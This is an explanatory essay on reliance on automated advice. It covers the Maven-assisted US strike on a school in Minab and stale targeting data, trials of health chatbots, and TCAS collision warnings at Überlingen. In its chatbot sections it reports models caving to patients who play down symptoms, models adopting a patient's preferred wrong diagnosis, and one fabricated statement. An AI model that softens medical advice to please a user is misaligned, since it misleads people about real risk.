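The rules allowed the same assumption. Under Pentagon doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike and must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The doctrine also includes an optional process, target vetting, in which reviewers test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and look at new images and any disagreement about what the target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but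 The Decoder notes that it remains unclear whether anyone started this optional process. Review by the civilian-harm team had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory either.

Adding reviewers does little good if each relies on the others. Suppose three people review a target, and each would notice an outdated record 90% of the time if they examined it properly. If all three do so independently, they miss one outdated record in 1,000. Now suppose that each assumes the other two are being careful, and examines only half the records properly. Each then catches 45% and misses 55%, and the share that all three miss is

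0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. A single careful reviewer would miss only one in ten. If all three consult nothing but the database that contains the error, they will miss it every time, however careful they are.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Cohen reports for CNN that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that approving the strikes despite the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

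The published reports do not explain how this fits with Bloomberg's account of staff who relied on Maven to flag stale records. The warnings may have appeared in one program while those staff worked in another. Or the commanders who bypassed the warnings may never have told the people later in the process, who then trusted a list that appeared to have no problems.

The warnings may also have been too common to help much in singling out the school. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, so a warning about age would have applied to many ordinary military sites as well. Clinicians override most hospital alerts for a similar reason. A warning that a record is old also doesn't show that the building now has a playground, so somebody still has to look. With weeks to spare, commanders could have had the flagged sites checked in order of likely harm to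 civilians. They could also have held back strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked, though this would have somewhat weakened a plan that aimed to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

### People, databases or AI

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, held a similar view, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told Bloomberg that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

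The record's history supports them. The building was misclassified long before the war, and the reviewers who looked at it after 2019 did not correct the error, even though they were not under wartime time pressure. American forces have also made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

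Officials in the Pentagon inquiry nevertheless told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, warns that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, and that design flaws can have outsized effects when so much of the work is automated. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says in the same article that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He argues that using AI to copy existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

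Some critics accept both explanations. Gândul's *AI nu a fost responsabil pentru atacul asupra școlii din Iran* summarises, in Romanian, an article in The Guardian that blames human decisions and criticises the press for focusing on Claude. It also argues that people exercise judgement in the friction of a slow decision, and that a faster process removes that friction.

The bad record explains how the school came to be among the candidates. Haste better explains why nobody removed it in February, since CNN's sources say directly that commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. The haste began with the Trump administration, which demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Maven made it practical to prepare so many targets so quickly. It is harder to judge whether a slower process would have saved the school. Reviewers with more time had already failed, but they might have looked harder if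 they had been about to approve a missile strike. The public evidence is weakest on the role of AI. Officials speak of overreliance, but nobody has published an account of a person who would have checked this site and did not because of Maven.

There is also no good evidence that Maven makes strikes safer overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes the claim by Maven's advocates that the system has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

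### Using AI to check the records

Central Command responded by having AI do more of the checking. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

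Checks of this kind would have had a good chance of catching the Minab error. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, which would send any mismatch to a person, and the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June. Such a comparison could have found the school's website and playground markings, which were evidence against the old label because they came from outside the military's records.

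Checking against public sources works less well for places that leave few traces, such as a private house or a small clinic. Analysts can learn something from a match with a school's website, but very little from a search that finds nothing. The military would need to test how many civilian sites the new functions miss, for example by running them on buildings whose use it already knows. Without that figure, the change could make the old misunderstanding worse. Before the strike, staff had no clear reason to expect Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Now that they do, they will be more tempted to treat an unflagged target as a checked one.

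Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and a planner drops the target, the wrong label stays in MIDB until someone corrects it, and the next user of the database may see the same error.

### What the military learned, and who answered for it

After a strike, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two are meant to establish whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target. Within a week, these indicated that the US was responsible for hitting the school. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to take its place.

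Central Command let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews for the separate investigation, although CNN's sources said the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes. Lewis considers this kind of information gap more dangerous than the choice between a human and a machine decision-maker. He says that unless somebody assesses the effects of operations that involve AI, the military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

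In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

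The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and President Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details. After US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, an inquiry led to administrative punishments for 16 service members, as Truthout recalls in *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. Punishing whoever gave the last approval at Minab would leave out the people who ran the databases and set the pace. Some researchers call this pattern a "moral crumple zone".

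The outside general submitted the Minab investigation in April, and Central Command has held it since. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said publicly in October that the investigation was still under way. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon maintains that position.

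## Chatbots that advise the public on symptoms

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom both supply the input and decide what to do about the advice. Unlike the officers who planned the strike on Minab, they can observe what they are describing, such as where it hurts and when it started. But they often do not know which of these facts matter, whereas a doctor typing findings into INTERNIST-1 usually did. The chatbot cannot examine them, and they seldom tell it whether they went to hospital.

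### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested whether such advice helps. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to play the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

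Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers merged their lists. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

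The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The Command R+ chatbot searched the web before answering. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

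Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. The course of action counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old and much weaker than the best current ones.

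### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions, which shows how much the models could do without a user in between.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
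| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model picks the right course of action from the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with users, they named one in about 69%, a drop of 26 percentage points, because users left out details or the models misread what users wrote. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in users' final answers, so more of the loss came from users not taking up correct suggestions.

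This split is approximate. The researchers asked the models for a list of conditions, whereas a user may only have asked whether to see a doctor. Some of the 26 points may therefore reflect the users' questions rather than their descriptions. Some users also probably named a condition they had thought of themselves, in which case users adopted even fewer of the chatbots' correct suggestions.

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with roughly 43% of answers correct, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models' own errors were part of the problem,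 since Llama 3 gave the right course of action less than half the time even with the full scenario.

### What users left out and what they passed over

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked facts that the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never gave the location of the pain, its severity or how often it came.

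The models also mishandled information they did have. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused almost entirely on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

Two users with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the user who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of a bleed, so GPT-4o was right to give it weight. But it should have asked the other user how the headache began before reassuring them. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was poor, because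 the symptoms could also have meant meningitis.

Users had trouble picking out the correct suggestions because these came mixed with wrong ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Doctors have also struggled to make good use of such models.

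Users would have scored higher if they had adopted more of the chatbot's suggestions, but that would not have solved the problem. The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so a user who copied out every suggestion would have named a relevant condition in about 69% of cases. A real patient who did the same would have had a couple of possible illnesses and no way to tell which to act on.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

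Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions, which developers often cite as evidence that a model is fit to give advice, were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. They used 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set, covering the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the scenarios. An exam question comes with the important facts already selected, so it doesn't test whether a model would obtain them from a worried person with a headache, or whether that person would understand the answer.

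Simulated patients did not perform like real users, although they seem closer to real use. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human users. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. Many later studies also rely on scripted or simulated patients, which can show that a model has a weakness but give little idea of how often it would affect real users.

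### Newer models and dedicated health tools

Current models do fairly well on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems and lung disease. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency exactly in 77.3% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. For high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of answers and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

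A product built for health questions has not always been safer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Some of those cases described patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes or close to respiratory failure.

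Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي* reports, in Arabic, on a randomised trial in *Nature Health* that had more encouraging results than the UK trial. The participants were 2,400 adults in China with no medical training. One group used LungDiag, a chatbot with added knowledge of respiratory disease, and the other searched the web with AI features switched off. The chatbot users got 81.2% of the diagnosis questions right, against 54.5% for the web searchers. The scores were much closer on the level of care each case needed, at 53.4% and 47.1%.

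LungDiag runs on GPT-4o, one of the models used in the UK trial, so a newer model cannot explain the better result. Its specialist knowledge and the narrower range of illnesses may both have helped. But the gain was smaller on whether to go to hospital, which is the main thing someone at home needs to know. This trial also used invented cases, so it could not show whether anyone would have gone.

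Some evidence on this comes from real patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care people intended to seek and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. The tool reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. None of these studies repeats the UK trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much a stronger general-purpose chatbot would reduce the loss in conversation.

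### Asking before advising

Doctors take a patient's history rather than rely on what the patient mentions first. In a 1975 study of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot can also take a history, and experiments with real users show that this improves the information it receives.

The largest of these is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study that Google researchers ran in the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned 13,917 people with symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as where the problem is, when it began and what makes it worse. Two chose their own questions. The researchers then compared the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with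 the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them.

All four versions of the chatbot that asked questions did better than the one that let the user lead. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57% from questioning. The user-led chatbot therefore listed the correct diagnosis in roughly 47% of cases if that figure means percentage points, or 59% if it means a relative increase.

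This is strong evidence that asking questions helps, because real users were randomly assigned to each version. The measure of accuracy is weaker, since only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis and some may have misremembered it. The study also assessed only the chatbot's lists, not what people did after reading them. In the UK trial, more correct answers were lost at that later stage, and better questions would not necessarily prevent those losses.

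Consumer chatbots still tend to give advice before asking questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, typed a short message into ChatGPT about throwing up and possible food poisoning. The reply began with possible causes and the common symptoms of food poisoning. It then advised sipping fluids and eating bland food, listed warning signs, and only at the end asked questions, including one about existing medical conditions. If the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting may be a sign of a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, but a patient too ill to read to the end would not reach the questions that might prompt them to mention the insulin.

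Hua and colleagues then tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four such cases in July 2026. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, this happened in none of the 12. The developers of these products could easily add a similar instruction because it is so short.

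The instruction did not make the models ask everything they needed to. In the vomiting case, none of the three asked about long-term illness or medication in its opening reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. The models were already more careful when the first message mentioned chest pain, which sounds alarming, and did worse when a dangerous illness sounded harmless. The test was small and used scripted patients, but it points to a real difficulty, since the chatbot has to ask about facts that the patient does not know are relevant. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

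### Patients who have made up their minds

More questions may not help when patients are already convinced of the wrong explanation. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 exam cases into conversations with a simulated patient. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient favoured a plausible but wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it. The contrary facts were still included, but with less emphasis.

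All six models became less accurate, by between 7 and 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as guessing among the four answers. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's preferred answer. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient's belief swayed the models, because random errors spread over three wrong answers would match that belief a third of the time, and the researchers had chosen the most tempting wrong answer for the patient to believe.

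Instructions to watch for bias helped only a little. Having another model, o1-mini, diagnose from the finished conversation helped much more, with gains of about 10 to 39 points for most models. O1-mini was built for careful reasoning, so part of the gain may come from its skill rather than from separating diagnosis from conversation. All the models in the study are old, and the stronger ones already resisted bias better.

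Current chatbots still have this problem. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports, in Romanian, on a British study from 2026 that ran 700 simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The chatbots kept advising the patient to see a doctor in all 350 conversations where the patient accepted the advice, but in 225 of 350 (64%) where the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests. The figure was 32% for a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel.

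These chatbots had the relevant facts and had made the right recommendation, so better input would not have helped. A patient is free to refuse a test, but a chatbot that drops its recommendation when the medical facts have not changed gives the patient a false impression of the risk. In the test of ChatGPT Health, remarks from family or friends playing down the symptoms also shifted the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care.

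### Taking the history before the appointment

A chatbot can also collect a patient's history and leave the decision to a doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients, or relatives who came with them, to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. PreA asked about the illness for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds.

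Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA on their own, against 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Help from staff made no measurable difference. On a five-point scale, specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69, against 1.73 for the control group's reports. But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so the difference mainly shows that a report with some patient history is more useful than one without any.

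The trial did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis. PreA's report agreed with the specialist's notes on about two-thirds of histories and diagnoses, and clearly disagreed on fewer than 6%. For the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. The specialists read the report before writing their notes, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was accurate. They do not seem to have simply copied it, because a statistical test could not distinguish their notes from those on patients who had not used PreA. The same test gave no sign that the better history changed their decisions.

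In a smaller American study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Before suggesting any diagnoses, AMIE summarised the information it had gathered and invited the patient to correct it. Eight weeks after the appointment, doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. AMIE had listed that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions for 88 of 98 patients, and put it first for 55.

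A doctor watched every conversation with AMIE, Google's chatbot, and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The doctors clarified clinical points in five cases and found one fabricated statement, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The study had no control group, and clinic staff had screened out emergencies, so it cannot show how AMIE would perform for anyone who types in a symptom at home.

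The conversations also exposed errors in the clinic's data. Two more patients had to leave the study because the reason for the visit in their charts was not what they wanted to discuss. Doctors who received AMIE's reports said that they could spend less of the appointment gathering information and more checking what they already had. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had not been able to read the report before seeing the patient.

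## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots may or may not follow

An aircraft's collision avoidance system can detect within seconds whether the pilots are following its advice, because their response changes the aircraft's altitude, whereas a health chatbot seldom receives information about whether its user went to hospital. The system's advice can still fail if the pilots react slowly or if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

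### How TCAS II works

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers set its rules and thresholds in advance, and it does not learn from past encounters. The United States began requiring it on airliners with more than 30 seats in 1993, and Europe followed in 2000.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the version of TCAS in use in 2002. TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and uses its antenna to determine the direction. The altitude comes from the other aircraft's own instruments. TCAS therefore cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and if a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS cannot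 recommend a way to avoid that aircraft.

Every second, TCAS recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the computers coordinate by radio so that they advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

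The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS assumes that they will start within five seconds and reach a vertical rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, it advises them to increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute and allows 2.5 seconds for them to respond.

### The last minute before the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace.

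One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines. He was also handling a delayed Airbus on another radio frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to phone him. He noticed the danger himself a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

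| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend". The captain starts down | TCAS: "climb, climb". The crew has just started down |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent". The captain complies | Still descending |
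| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Still descending |
| 8 | Still descending | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent again, but the controller's second call interrupted the discussion.

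The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. If both crews had relied on the same source, either one would probably have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

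### What TCAS and the controller could detect

| | TCAS advice | The controller's instruction | What the aircraft were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS computers | Both advisories | No information | Up-to-date altitudes of both aircraft |
| Controller | No information, because he missed the Boeing's radio report | His own instruction | A radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds |
| Boeing crew | Their own advisory | Audible on the shared frequency | The other aircraft's symbol on a small display, and its lights |
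| Tupolev crew | Their own advisory | Addressed to them | The other aircraft's symbol on a small display, and its lights |

The controller did not receive TCAS advisories automatically. The Boeing crew could not report their advisory at once because his exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. When they did report it, both pilots began speaking at the same time, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the rest. His radar did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left.

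The TCAS computers had much better information about how their advice was carried out. The Tupolev's computer recorded a descent of roughly 2,000 feet per minute while it was advising a climb. Its rules then produced "increase climb", which is meant for a crew that is climbing too slowly. The Boeing's computer, meanwhile, advised a faster descent. The BFU found that the gap between the two aircraft shrank when the captain complied.

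The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller's instructions and a TCAS advisory. Their operations manual ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument, yet it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guidance was also contradictory. Flight International lists it among the documents that gave controllers precedence, and it described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but it also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. None of the Tupolev pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

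Russia objected to the BFU's conclusions, arguing that the Boeing crew had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend and so had a real chance to avoid the collision. But the controller's call did not give the Tupolev's position, and the Boeing's captain was flying alone because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. Coordinated advice from TCAS also works only if each crew can count on the other to follow it. If the captain had guessed that the Tupolev's crew would ignore TCAS and had climbed, he could still have met the Tupolev if its crew had changed their minds and climbed too.

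In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advisories even when they conflict with a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. It later recommended that aircraft transmit these advisories to controllers automatically.

### Reversing the advice

TCAS version 7, which both aircraft carried, could in principle have reversed its advice and told the Boeing to climb. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev never met this condition because they were descending together less than 100 feet apart. The designers had made reversals difficult because frequent changes of advice would reduce pilots' trust in the system.

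Eurocontrol's simulations found that a modification that already existed at the time of the Überlingen collision would have reversed the advice and kept the aircraft far enough apart, provided the Boeing crew followed the new advice. TCAS version 7.1, published in 2008, included a later form of this modification. The computer now monitors whether each aircraft is following its advisory. If one is not, and the two are still converging, TCAS reverses the advice to the crew that is complying and gives the other crew advice that matches what they are already doing. At Überlingen, it would have advised the Boeing crew to climb and the Tupolev crew to descend.

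Version 7.1 also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood and flown in the wrong direction, with "level off, level off".

### ACAS X and slow pilots

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, takes into account uncertainty about how pilots will respond before it gives any advice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

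Its engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of steps in which each action changes the odds of what happens next. The state describes the relative position and speeds of the two aircraft. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that the model gives a large penalty for a near collision, meaning less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller penalties that discourage needless disruption. A computer then works out, in advance, a score for each action a in each state s:

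Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability that state s′ follows, and V is the best score obtainable from s′. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores in the finished table and picks the action with the best score. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), it can issue one of 16 advisories or none.

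The calculation accounts for the pilot through P. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the model uses a geometric distribution for the delay before a pilot responds, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance, q, of starting in each second. The probability that the pilot still hasn't started after k seconds is (1 − q)^k.

If q is 0.2, the average delay is five seconds, but under the geometric distribution 33% of pilots have not started after five seconds and 11% have not started after ten. An advisory that works only if the pilot starts within five seconds therefore works 67% of the time, and one that allows ten seconds works 89% of the time. Both would always work if every pilot took exactly five seconds. A calculation that includes the variation in delay therefore favours advice that leaves room for a slow response, often by giving it earlier. Earlier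 warnings include more false alarms, which the smaller penalties limit.

ACAS X also makes some allowance for faulty input. When it looks up the scores, it takes account of other positions the aircraft might be in, as well as the measured one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that ACAS X reverses its advice less often than TCAS, and that pilot delay is one reason some risk remains. A model of delay covers only part of the problem, because pilots may also decide to act against the advice, as the Tupolev crew did when they descended instead of climbing.

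### How often pilots follow the advice

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to measure how often pilots followed resolution advisories (RAs). Their shorter article, *What's Going On Up There?*, gives the main results from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38% of RAs, and in 58% of cases they did not follow the advice or flew in the opposite direction.

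Timing accounts for some of this. The study assessed responses at 8 and 12 seconds, and the lower figure seems to be for 8 seconds. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds and then accelerates as gently as the training guidance suggests needs about three more seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so 8 seconds leaves little margin. The Boeing captain at Überlingen, who in the BFU's judgement reacted correctly, needed about 12 seconds. Results in the European study were markedly better at 12 seconds, though pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

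Slow reactions do not explain all of the non-compliance. FlightGlobal reports that adherence to "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted, and that opposite reactions reached 22%. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, gives 34% for opposite reactions. The 22% figure appears to cover only climb and descend advisories, and the 34% figure all types. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that about 50 aircraft a day were flying with resolution advisories switched off. It adds that the researchers did not investigate why pilots failed to comply.

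Radar shows what the aircraft did but not what the pilots could see. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and correctly judged that they could ignore the advice. Even so, manoeuvring opposite to the advice is hard to defend, because the other crew may be following coordinated advice that sends them in the same direction.

Airbus offers a function that shows pilots how to fly the manoeuvre or, when the autopilot is on, flies it for them. This should raise adherence to the warnings, but with the autopilot on, the system no longer only gives advice.

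### When the best action is the worse advice

An adviser can also take low adherence as given and change what it recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study how to do this. Most systems that recommend actions calculate the best plan on the assumption that people will carry it out in full. Their model instead assumes that a person follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done without it:

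actual behaviour = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

In a hypothetical choice between two treatments, plan A succeeds 95% of the time if the patient follows it, but only 20% of the time if not, perhaps because stopping halfway is dangerous. Plan B succeeds 85% of the time if followed and 75% if not. At 70% adherence, A succeeds in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5% of cases, and B in 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 75% = 82%.

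| Adherence | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 82.0% |
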